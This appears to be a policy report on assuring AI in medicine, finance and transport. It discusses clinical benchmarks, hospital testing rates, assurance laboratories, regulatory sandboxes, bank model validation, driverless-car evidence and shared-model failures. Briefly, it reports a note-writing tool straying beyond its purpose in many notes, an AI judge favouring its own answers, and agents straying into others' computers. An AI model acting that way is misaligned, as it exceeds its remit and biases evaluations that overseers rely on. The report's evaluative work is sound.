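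PhysicianBench tests whether models can do tasks inside electronic health records. It has 100 tasks across 21 specialties. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that the benchmark checks both the state of the record and the model's reasoning. *PhysicianBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 31.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 6.0%. GPT-5.5 solved fewer than a third of the tasks consistently over three runs.

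Physicians comparing written answers put two of these models in the opposite order. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, gave 149 US physicians pairs of answers to questions that other physicians had recently asked, without saying which AI had written which. For each AI they calculated

win difference = (wins − losses) ÷ comparisons

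On accuracy, GPT-5.5 had a win difference of −21.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of −2.1%. Answer length may explain part of GPT-5.5's deficit, because it gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and its win difference on accuracy was close to zero when its answer was longer.

The reversal affects how an agency should spend its money. In an invented example, a general test costs £10,000 per product and a hospital trial costs £500,000. Trying ten products in hospitals would cost £5 million, while giving all ten the general test and trying only the best three in hospitals would cost £1.6 million. But an agency that chose the three by physicians' opinions of short answers could discard the model that is best at working in patient records. The cheaper approach is worthwhile only if the general test involves much the same work as the job.

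Broad comparisons give more support to the view that general ability predicts performance in a sector. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes BRIDGE as a test of 95 language models on 87 tasks from real clinical data in nine languages. *BRIDGE* (2025) found that larger models significantly and consistently outperformed smaller ones. *LiveClin* (2026), by contrast, found that newer releases sometimes did worse than older ones on clinical cases, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

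These results are compatible. When models differ widely in ability, as 95 models of all sizes do, ranking them by general ability will put most of them in the right order in almost any field. General ability is a much weaker guide among a few leading models, which are the ones a hospital is likely to be choosing between. A high rank also doesn't guarantee adequate performance, since even the strongest models in BRIDGE were unreliable on tasks that resemble everyday clinical paperwork.

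### General models against specialised ones

If general models beat specialised ones at medicine, that would be some evidence that general ability carries over to specific sectors. Findings so far have varied. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that small models trained on clinical notes substantially outperformed much larger general models that were given only instructions and a few examples. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) reported that GPT-4, with careful prompting and no special medical training, scored 90.2% on MedQA. But in *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), general models gave relevant, evidence-based answers to only 2% to 10% of the questions, compared with 24% and 58% for two specialised products. One product searched the medical literature, and the other could run new comparative studies on request.

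The GPT-4 result came from an exam and the 2024 comparison from real questions, so both could be right. Results also vary by task within a specialty. In *PsychiatryBench*, Google's specialised MedGemma was better than nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders, but it scored 81.7% on planning treatment, while the best general models scored about 96%. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that medical models other than MedGemma did not beat several general ones, but warns that this doesn't show that medical training is useless, because the models also differed in age and size. Specialised models can be much cheaper. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, the smallest MedGemma's computing cost was about one five-hundredth of the most expensive rival's.

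Two studies from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about OpenEvidence, a clinical question-answering tool that many US physicians use. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) covers the dispute between the company and researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group.

| | NYU Langone study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 500 from HealthBench and MedQA | 187 from HealthBench |
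| Real questions | 100, from a ChatGPT service | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Physicians judging | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| Method for real questions | Score each answer separately | Compare answers in pairs |
| Ahead overall | General models | OpenEvidence |
| Disputed interest | The company alleges that the researchers were building a rival product | The company ran the survey and paid the physicians |

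Feng and colleagues suggest that physicians may bring different questions to each product. If so, each tool did best on the questions its own users ask, and a hospital whose staff ask other questions can't use either study to decide which one to buy. But the source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement, because the two teams also got conflicting results on HealthBench, which both used. NYU used a panel of AI models to mark the benchmark answers, while Feng and colleagues used physicians and tested newer versions of GPT and Claude.

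Neither study is strong enough to settle the question. The NYU researchers stand by their results and say they disclosed their interests properly. In the study by Feng and colleagues, only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed completed the survey. OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 33.8 percentage points among physicians who already had accounts with it and by 22.6 among those who did not. The lead among physicians without accounts makes simple favouritism an unlikely explanation, but an independent body with no product to sell would have been a better organiser.

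Feng and colleagues also asked the three general models to judge the same pairs of answers. They measured agreement with the physicians' rankings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for an identical order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for a reversed order. Gemini averaged 0.467, Claude 0.267 and GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers, −0.200. Combining all three gave −0.067. The AI judges generally agreed with physicians about which product was best, so they could help to identify it. But a shared tool that marks medical answers automatically needs checking against specialists in the field if it is used for finer comparisons, and the sector has to pay for that checking.

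### Finance

There is less evidence in finance, and most of it covers only test questions. In *Fino1* (2025), Qian, Zhou and colleagues tested whether techniques that improve a model's general reasoning also improve its reasoning about financial text, tables and equations. The gains were inconsistent. A small model they trained on financial problems did better on average than a general model almost nine times its size, much as small clinical models had done in 2023.

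*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues, 2025) is closer to an analyst's work. Its 537 questions, written by industry experts, require a model to search company filings and analyse them. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest general models at the time, came first with 46.8%. Its strong general standing carried over to finance, but it was still wrong more often than right. Models have improved a great deal since.

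Neither study examined whether a model's errors led to bad loans or missed fraud when a bank used it. Among these studies, finance therefore has no published equivalent of the Kenyan trial, although banks may hold better evidence privately.

### Why road evidence is expensive

Driving has a widely accepted outcome measure, the number of people hurt per mile, but deaths are rare, which makes comparisons difficult. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate how far a driverless fleet would have to travel without a death to show that its death rate was no higher.

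If deaths occur independently at a rate r per mile, the chance of no deaths in m miles is

P(no deaths) = e^(−rm)

A claim with 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is no higher than r requires this chance to be 5% or less. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would then have been unlikely to drive so far without a death.

m = −ln(0.05) ÷ r = 3.00 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. One death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the rate matched that of human drivers. After a major software update, some of the earlier miles would no longer count.

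Driverless fleets now have enough mileage for useful comparisons of less severe crashes. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) of Waymo compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. Waymo's safety data through September 2025 covered 127 million miles and showed 91% fewer such crashes.

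These results are much better evidence than any simulator could provide, because they come from the finished product in real traffic. But they don't establish the death rate, since even a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average US driver would have a 25% chance of covering 127 million miles without a death. Injuries are a reasonable guide to deaths, because both tend to follow from violent crashes, but relying on them is an assumption about construct validity. Waymo also supplied the analysis, and performance in warm US cities that its engineers have mapped in detail is a limited guide to performance in Minneapolis snow or to how another company's cars would perform.

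Simulators and test tracks are the practical alternative to waiting for vehicles to drive hundreds of millions of miles. A public body could use the Waymo record to check which simulator scores would have predicted the crashes that occurred. A simulator that passed this check would be worth sharing among manufacturers, but someone has to pay for the road data first.

### Ability may carry over when safety does not

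A model whose medical knowledge carries over to a clinic can still do harm there. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. The AI's treatment guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, and it invented information in 3.4%. Yet physicians on the review panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 cases (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 other cases, the tool fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first notes.

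This tool would have scored nearly full marks on a benchmark that measured agreement with guidelines. Such a score reflects the average answer, but safety depends on the worst answers and on whether anyone catches them. In the later trial, Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 pieces of advice that accompanied the tool's most serious alerts. The experts judged 42 to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. In 716 cases, they also considered the clinician's decision to follow or not follow the advice unjustified, a problem that no test of the model could have found.

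The formula for driverless cars also shows that even a large trial provides little evidence about rare harms. Nobody linked a serious adverse event to the Kenyan tool among the 4,693 patients analysed in its group. If patients are treated as independent, that result is still compatible with one serious harm in roughly 1,600 patients (3 ÷ 4,693). At that rate, a tool used for a million consultations would seriously harm more than 600 people.

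Some safety results carry over well across sectors. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, Anthropic discovered that its unreleased Mythos model could detect severe vulnerabilities in all major web browsers and operating systems, and then gave several organisations access so that they could secure their systems. The finding mattered to both hospitals and banks because they run the same browsers and operating systems.

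General tests may also be useful for measuring consistency. In the Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, two participants sent a model very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. A general test that rewords the same question many times could have exposed this weakness before any patient was involved.

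Cheap general tests are useful as a first filter because failing one is more informative than passing it. If a model gives opposite advice on the same question in a laboratory test, a product built on it probably will too, unless the supplier has added a safeguard. If the model passes, a hospital learns only that one cause of failure is less likely.

### What newer models may have changed

Most of the evidence from real users is about models from 2024 and early 2025, and scores on some tests have risen quickly since then. In *PhysicianBench*, GPT-5.4 completed 27.7% of the health-record tasks and its immediate successor completed 46.3%. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users will benefit or the gap between test scores and results with real users will widen.

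Newer models could plausibly fix one of the two failures by asking about missing symptoms, as a doctor would, so that users need to volunteer less. Greater knowledge alone seems less likely to help a worried person choose between a right suggestion and a wrong one, though a model that gave one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities might help.

A standalone test score may predict performance better for an AI agent than for a model that advises a user, because the agent carries out tasks itself, such as updating a patient's record. But using an agent also removes the clinician who might have rejected a bad recommendation. If an agent had acted on all 1,000 pieces of advice that the Kenyan experts reviewed, it would have acted on the 42 that were unsafe or inappropriate.

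Repeating the Oxford study with current models would show how much has changed and need not be expensive. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total. The main costs were the researchers' time and that of the seven doctors who wrote and checked the scenarios, and most of that work would not need repeating. Hospitals and regulators can rarely run such studies themselves, but a central institute could run this one on each new generation of models. It would be a general tool that tests people as well as software, and the health service would only have to supply new scenarios as the old ones leaked into training data.

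## What holds back assurance in medicine, finance and transport

A shortage of test tools, specialists, data, legal authority or money can hold back assurance in a sector. Even a study run by a central institute needs doctors to write its scenarios, and they may not have time. People in the sector may not know which shortage is the bottleneck. A hospital with no testing budget will say that it needs money, but once it has the money, it may find that it treats too few patients to test anything properly.

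Public evidence is best in medicine, where researchers have surveyed hospitals nationally and the UK regulator has tested its rules on real products. Banks have long experience of checking models but publish little about what they find. In transport, the makers of self-driving vehicles hold most of the safety evidence.

### A national network of health laboratories

Shah, Halamka, Saria and colleagues proposed the best-known remedy for medicine in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), in the medical journal JAMA. They wrote that the United States had no public, nationwide way to evaluate health AI objectively and monitor its effects in clinics. Under their proposal, a public-private partnership would support laboratories that tested models against agreed practices and shared the reports widely, so that many hospitals could use one laboratory's work. According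 to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, they also considered local, commercial and government-run laboratories, and suggested starting with a few that tried different approaches.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members include hospitals, technology companies and start-ups, tried to build the network. It said the laboratories would evaluate models before, during and after their introduction, and would not be part of any government regulatory process. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, promoted a network of roughly 30 laboratories. CHAI's founding health systems pledged $1.25 million. If that was the total pledged, it came to about $42,000 per planned laboratory, before any other income.

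Opponents in Congress thought the plan gave private companies a regulator's power. In May 2024 Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks, a Republican, said such laboratories showed "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture", according to Gizmodo. Other Republicans warned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, against handing its responsibilities to a body that did not guarantee small businesses a place in its governance. Critics speaking for start-ups, including the venture capital firm a16z, argued that Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic would gain control over which products reached the market. Developers also had reason to worry about their intellectual property, especially if the laboratories were inside academic medical centres. In July 2024 the two federal officials who had joined CHAI's board as observers stepped down, according to *Federal officials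 withdrawal from health AI coalition* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The plan also had practical gaps. In October 2024, about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met in Las Vegas and were still asking who the laboratories' customers would be, who would pay, and how poorer hospitals would see the results. At the time, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

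Anderson now calls the idea a mistake and says it collapsed in early 2025 after conversations with hospitals. One of the best-resourced hospitals in the country told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models and could not afford to oversee many more. CHAI's members wanted help monitoring the tools they had already bought more than they wanted tests before purchase. If Anderson is right, the laboratories would not have met the members' main need. But he had a motive to describe a political retreat as a response to members, and the attacks on CHAI had begun months before those conversations.

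CHAI did certify one partnership that looked much like a laboratory. Two medical schools, Icahn at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta, supplied patient records without names to BeeKeeperAI, a software company. Developers could run their heart failure models on these records inside the company's secure platform. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reports that the partnership would use nationally representative data and could not provide local validation.

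In October 2025, the US deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, wrote in *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* (Washington Examiner) that they would "not force taxpayers to fund assurance labs" or any other regulatory model they could not hold accountable. *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported two certified laboratories at about that time. Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI soon afterwards.

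O'Neill and Makary's point about accountability has some merit. If most hospitals came to expect a private laboratory's approval, the laboratory could keep a product off the market, and the developer would have nobody to appeal to. But in their article they do not say who should help hospitals test AI instead.

CHAI now promotes companies that help hospitals manage their AI, and in February 2026 it asked those companies to stop describing themselves as certified. Smaller projects have taken up parts of the original idea. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a laboratory for models that predict heart disease and related conditions. The US NIH, which funds medical research, ran a pilot with MITRE on assurance for AI in research. A laboratory for one group of diseases needs fewer datasets and fewer kinds of specialist than a national network, so it may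 be easier to fund.

### How many hospitals test AI on their own patients

The best figures on local testing come from an annual survey of US hospitals. ONC, the health department's technology office, analysed the answers on predictive AI, which calculates risks such as a patient's chance of developing sepsis. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic records. Of these, 82% had tested at least a few models for accuracy on their own data, but fewer had tested all or most of their models.

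| Hospitals that tested all or most models on their own data, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users of predictive AI | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent hospitals | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access hospitals (small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Customers of the leading records supplier | 80% | 64% | 63% |
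| Customers of other records suppliers | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Independent hospitals are falling behind multi-hospital systems in testing AI models. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that tested most of their models for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% in multi-hospital systems and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. A system can have one team test a model once and use the result in several hospitals, while an independent hospital has to find the whole team itself.

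The gap between customers of different records suppliers is harder to interpret, because ONC's comparison does not separate two possible explanations. The leading supplier may provide better testing tools, in which case good shared tools would help hospitals that use other suppliers. Or richer hospitals, which can afford testing anyway, may be more likely to buy from the leading supplier.

These rates probably make hospitals' testing look better than it is. About half of those invited responded, with one person answering for each hospital. "Evaluated" could mean anything from an afternoon with a spreadsheet to a month of work by statisticians. Another 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy.

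Poorer hospitals may also need local tests more. Paige Nong, who led a study of the 2023 survey, says in a University of Minnesota summary that many better-funded hospitals design models for their own patients and then check them, while hospitals with fewer resources buy products off the shelf. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, which argues for evaluating tools in the setting where they will be used, reports that testing was less common in rural hospitals and in those serving deprived areas. So the hospitals least able to test a product often serve patients its developer is less likely to have studied.

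Language models have spread faster than the ability to check them. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI within their records systems in 2024. Among hospitals that did no regular local testing of their predictive models, 28% used it. The share was 40% among hospitals that tested most of their models for accuracy and bias and also monitored them, but just as many of these hospitals were waiting until the following year. A year later, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) put use of generative AI at 77%, counting use inside or outside the records system. The most common application was software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note.

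Experience with evaluating predictive AI only partly prepares organisations to evaluate generative AI. A hospital can automatically compare a sepsis score with patients' later diagnoses, but to check an AI-written consultation note, someone who knows what happened in the consultation has to read it.

Shortages of money and staff are hard to separate, because a hospital with enough money can usually hire someone. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* describes a survey by an association of hospital finance managers in which 18% of health systems reported mature AI programmes. Most of those had revenue above $1 billion a year. Only half reported enough resources to introduce AI tools.

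Small hospitals also have a shortage that hiring will not fix. AHA's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026), a guide from the American Hospital Association, names low patient volume alongside missing expertise and resources. Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of sepsis cases a tool detects. If the true share is p and the hospital wants a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus d, it needs about

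n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

cases of sepsis. With p at 80% and d at 5 percentage points, n is 246. A hospital that sees 60 cases a year would need about four years to collect them, and the supplier would probably have changed the tool by then. Accepting a margin of 10 points would cut the wait to about a year. Ten similar hospitals that pooled their cases could reach the narrower margin in five months, although the pooled result could hide a fault that affects only one of them. For these hospitals, a grant for shared data would do more good than ten separate grants for testing staff.

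### What the AI Airlock cost and found

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has run a much smaller programme than the one CHAI planned. Its AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator and developers try out the rules on real products under controlled conditions. According to MHRA, the government has given it £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029. Each year's funding is about a tenth of the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund.

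MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven products from the year to March 2026, chosen from 51 applications. Four took part only in workshops, where experts discussed hypothetical situations. The other three were also tested on controlled data or in a real setting, without being used in decisions about patients. At seven products a year, the new budget would come to about £170,000 per product. That is not a fair measure of the price of assurance, because the Airlock exists to find where the rules fail and does not approve products.

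Its most informative case was TORTUS, a note-writing tool of the kind that many US hospitals now use. The developer tested two safeguards, first on controlled data and then in a shadow run, which processes real consultations without affecting care. The safeguard that removed invented content worked in both settings. The one that blocked attempts to manipulate the model greatly reduced unwanted behaviour in the controlled test but had no significant effect in the shadow run, because real users were not attempting manipulation. A standard attack test would therefore have overstated that safeguard's benefit to these clinicians.

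The shadow run also found that TORTUS strayed beyond its stated purpose in about 39% of real-world notes without active guardrails and in 20% with them. The safeguard against manipulation made no significant difference by itself, so other controls presumably account for most of the improvement. A 20% rate is still high for a product whose regulatory class depends on doing documentation rather than diagnosis.

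TORTUS had a real-world precision of 0.989, so about 1 in 90 of the outputs counted was wrong. Workshop participants worried that clinicians would stop checking such a reliable tool. If errors were independent, a clinician who checked 20 outputs would find nothing wrong about 80% of the time (0.989 to the power of 20), so checking would usually feel like wasted effort. MHRA now regards human review as a safeguard that can weaken over time. It suggests monitoring signs such as how long clinicians spend reviewing a note and how much they edit it, which has to be done where people use the tool.

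Other products in the programme had data problems that more computing power or better test software would do little to solve. The developer of DeepX AI, which sorts skin lesions by cancer risk, wanted to know whether records from other countries could make up for scarce UK data on some groups of patients. Eye2Gene detects genetic eye diseases so rare that few cases will ever be available for monitoring. Panakeia analyses tissue samples for cancer, and laboratories can disagree about the correct answer.

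The Airlock also found gaps in the law. Developers that expect to update their AI often would like the regulator to agree in advance which changes they can make without a new assessment, but UK law has no formal provision for this. MHRA's report recommends creating one. The checks for entry to the lowest-risk device class do not verify what a manufacturer says its product is for. Wellness products are outside MHRA's remit until they acquire a medical purpose, which can happen gradually as a company adds features that each look harmless.

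An independent evaluation by the research agency Woodnewton found participants very satisfied with the programme but impatient for it to produce clearer guidance. Six months had been too short for testing, and participants wanted more technical AI expertise within the programme. The MHRA's own recommendations are mostly for guidance, and the main cost of producing it is experienced staff. The MHRA's *AI Airlock* page invites applications for a third phase on monitoring products after launch, which CHAI's members had also identified as a need.

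### Staffing at the FDA

The Biden administration gave a shortage of FDA staff as one reason for wanting private laboratories. The Trump administration rejected the laboratories and cut the staff further. In March 2025 the health department announced that the FDA would lose about 3,500 full-time posts, but said that drug and device reviewers would keep their jobs. Assurance depends on how many reviewers can judge a language model, which neither the total nor the promise shows.

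O'Neill and Makary look to AI to ease the workload. They say thousands of FDA staff use an AI tool each day, and that it lets reviewers finish in minutes some scientific tasks that used to take days. If so, it is a good example of a general tool easing a shortage of specialists. But they report only speed and use, not whether reviewers catch as many faults with the tool as without it. The tool also gives the FDA no new evidence about how a product performs in a particular hospital.

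### How banks check their models

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose, and a bad model can cost them a great deal. The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency described the standard method for managing this risk in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority applied similar principles to large UK banks from May 2024.

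1. The bank keeps an inventory of every model, with its purpose, its owner and how much damage it could do. Riskier models get closer scrutiny.
2. People who did not build the model validate it. They examine its assumptions and data, compare it with alternatives and check its past predictions against what happened.
3. The bank monitors the model in use and sets limits that trigger a review.

A bank can monitor a loan model with simple arithmetic. Suppose the model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers (2%) will default. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14. A bank that saw 230 defaults, about two standard deviations above the prediction, would have reason to investigate. If it saw 290, the model would almost certainly be wrong for current conditions. In practice, defaults rise together in a recession, so the bank would look at the economy before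 concluding that the model was at fault.

Hospitals have set up committees to oversee AI, which ONC compares to the "three lines of defense" in banks. In a bank, the staff who use a model, a risk team and internal auditors all help check it. Bank regulators, however, can require banks to have all three.

Language models bought from a vendor make every step harder. The bank may leave them out of its inventory, because AI often comes inside a product bought for another purpose. Validators cannot examine training data that the vendor keeps secret. Much of a language model's output also cannot be checked against a later outcome, as a credit model's predictions can be checked against loan repayments. If the model summarises customer complaints, someone has to read the summaries to check them. Reading 400 summaries at ten minutes each takes about 67 hours. Repeating this for monthly updates would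 take 800 hours a year, about half of one person's working time, for a single application.

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that a third of the AI uses firms reported came from third parties, nearly double the share two years earlier. Only 34% of firms said they fully understood the AI they used, while 46% said they partly understood it. Firms gave third-party models as one reason for not understanding it fully.

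Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, has published early results from a study of security chiefs in finance, health, energy, defence and information technology. The security chiefs wanted independent assessment but said no market of assessors has the scale and competence to provide it. They also said nobody can reliably reconstruct what information an AI system had, or how its operators had set it up, at the time of a past decision. This is a serious problem for a bank that must explain to a customer or a court why it refused a loan six months ago.

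Small institutions seem worst placed, as in medicine. Clinton reports that community banks face the same attackers as large banks with a fraction of the staff and capital. His evidence is fairly weak, because his group represents companies that would gain from the incentives it favours, and it used AI tools to find what the five sectors' reports had in common. The evidence also concerns security more than whether a model makes fair or accurate decisions. But the point about small banks is plausible, since the fixed cost of a validation team is a much larger share of their income.

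### The Treasury Committee and live testing

Financial regulators already have wide powers, but Parliament has complained that they use them too little. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA for a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on what senior managers must understand about the AI they are responsible for. It also called for AI-specific stress tests.

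The committee's diagnosis differs from the usual case for sector funding because a grant for test tools would not solve the problem it identifies. A bank that does not know what its regulator will accept may hold back a useful product or release a poorly tested one. To write clear guidance, the regulator needs staff who understand both lending and language models, and banks and AI companies can usually pay such people more than the regulator can.

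The FCA's main practical programme is AI Live Testing, which began in late 2025. Firms try an AI product in real markets, with advice from the regulator and a specialist assurance company on how to test and monitor it. The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, which shows that large banks will volunteer. The FCA planned to evaluate the scheme around the end of 2026, so its value for finding faults is still unproven. Volunteers are also likely to have good controls, so they are a poor guide to what other firms lack.

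### How a self-driving vehicle earns approval

Nobody can drive a new vehicle far enough to prove that it rarely causes deaths, so developers and regulators combine several kinds of test. They begin with a database of scenarios, which are descriptions of situations the vehicle must handle, such as a car cutting in from the next lane. The parameters of that scenario include each car's speed, the gap between them, how sharply the other car turns and how wet the road is.

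Even one scenario with five parameters, each taking ten values, has 100,000 combinations to test. At ten minutes per run, a test track working day and night would need almost two years to cover them. A simulator can run them all in far less time and identify the few hundred where the vehicle comes closest to a crash. Engineers then repeat some of these on a track. If the real vehicle brakes later than the simulated one, they know the simulator is wrong and by roughly how much.

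Road trials come next, mainly to find situations that nobody thought to put in the database. After approval, the manufacturer monitors the fleet, and a near miss becomes a new scenario for everyone's simulator if the manufacturer shares it.

Data sharing is the weak point. The University of Warwick runs Safety Pool, a scenario database to which different organisations can contribute. But developers own the detailed recordings from their vehicles, and those recordings are commercially valuable. Police and insurance records of crashes rarely include what the vehicle's sensors detected in the seconds beforehand. Near misses are far more common than crashes and could reveal a fault earlier, but companies may never share their records of them.

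The law determines how much of this a public body can demand, and it differs widely between countries.

- **Great Britain.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will require government authorisation for self-driving vehicles, which must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. It makes a company legally responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and it gives officials powers to demand information and investigate incidents. The government aims to have the whole scheme in force in the second half of 2027 and planned to permit small passenger services from spring 2026.
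- **United States.** Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which were written mostly for brakes, lights and crash protection and do not test driving software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate defects and order recalls, and since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. It does not approve the software before sale.
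- **United Nations.** Countries that apply UN vehicle rules have had a regulation on automated lane-keeping since 2021. A draft regulation for automated driving more generally went forward for a vote in June 2026, and even if adopted then, it could not take effect before 2027. It combines tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring on the road. The United States does not belong to the agreement under which countries recognise each other's approvals, so the regulation would not bind it.

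Britain therefore has legal powers that it cannot yet fully use, and US regulators get much of their evidence only after a crash. In both countries, a better simulator would help developers more than it would help the public judge them. Regulators would still need the right to see the road data and engineers who can tell whether the simulator matches it.

### Which input is scarcest

The table rates how strong the public evidence is that a shortage of each input is holding back assurance. "Absent" means there is little evidence of a shortage, but the sector may still have one.

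| | Test tools | Specialists | Data | Legal authority | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak: hospitals with one records supplier test more, perhaps because they are richer | Weak: hard to separate from money | Strong: small hospitals, rare diseases and some patient groups have too few cases | Strong in the UK: no formal provision for planned updates | Strong: testing rates differ sharply between independent hospitals and systems |
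| Finance | Weak: existing methods fit language models poorly | Weak: security chiefs report too few assessors | Weak: many firms only partly understand their AI | Absent: the complaint is about unused powers and missing guidance | Absent for large banks, weak for small ones |
| Transport | Weak: simulators need checking against real roads | Absent | Strong: developers hold most road recordings | Strong: the British scheme is incomplete and US regulators do not approve software before sale | Absent |

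Medicine is the only one of the three sectors where money is clearly a main constraint, and even there it would help most if spent on monitoring and pooled data in small hospitals. The next step in finance is guidance and information from vendors, and in transport it is access to road data.

A better general tool would help most where specialists spend their time on repetitive reading. If software could reliably pick out the 40 complaint summaries in 400 that need human review, the bank's 800 hours a year would fall to 80, and a hospital could check clinical notes in the same way. Bank staff and clinicians would first have to check that the software picks out the right cases. A tool that detects when a vendor has changed its model would also help both, because they could retest when the model changes instead of once a year.

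Secure platforms like BeeKeeperAI's are another kind of general tool. They could ease the shortage of data by letting hospitals pool cases without handing over records, but very rare diseases would still have few cases to pool. Regulators need legal powers, rather than tools, to make vendors describe their training data or carmakers release data on near misses.

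## Risks that do not stay within one sector

A transport regulator with full access to road data would still see only what happens in transport. Suppose a fault in one language model disrupts a rail operator's help desk, a bank's loan assistant and a hospital's triage tool on the same morning. Three regulators would each see part of the problem, and perhaps none would realise that it had a single cause. Risks also cross sectors when criminals use a model to attack whichever organisation is easiest to break into, when an AI agent strays from its task and enters someone else's computers, and when a general assistant gives medical, financial or legal advice that no sector regulator has checked.

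Researchers have measured shared faults fairly well. The evidence on the other three problems is thinner, and much of it comes from a few incidents in 2026.

### When ten firms fail together

Correlated failure comes from many organisations relying on the same model or component. Researchers call this reliance algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field has the same crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can do harm even without a sudden shock. When many organisations adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if that algorithm is the most accurate choice for each of them alone.

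Suppose that ten firms use AI to screen payments, and that each firm's AI fails on 1% of days.

| | Ten models that fail independently | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms failing per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one firm fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that two or more fail | 0.4% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1% |

With the shared model, all ten firms fail together on three or four days a year. An evaluator who examined only one firm could not tell whether it shared a model with the others, because its failure rate would be 1% either way. If half of each firm's failures came from a common model and half from its own software, all ten would still fail together on about 0.5% of days.

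The harm from a failure depends on whether organisations can cover for each other. Suppose ten hospitals use AI models that fail on 1% of days, and each hospital's failure causes 1 unit of harm when neighbouring hospitals can take its patients and 10 units when none can. If each hospital has its own model and the failures are independent, the average harm is 0.1 units a day. If all ten share one model, they fail together, and the average is 1 unit a day (0.01 × 10 hospitals × 10 units). The shared model would have to fail on only 0.1% of days to do as little harm as the separate ones. It might achieve that, because ten customers can pay for more testing than one.

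### Experiments on shared errors

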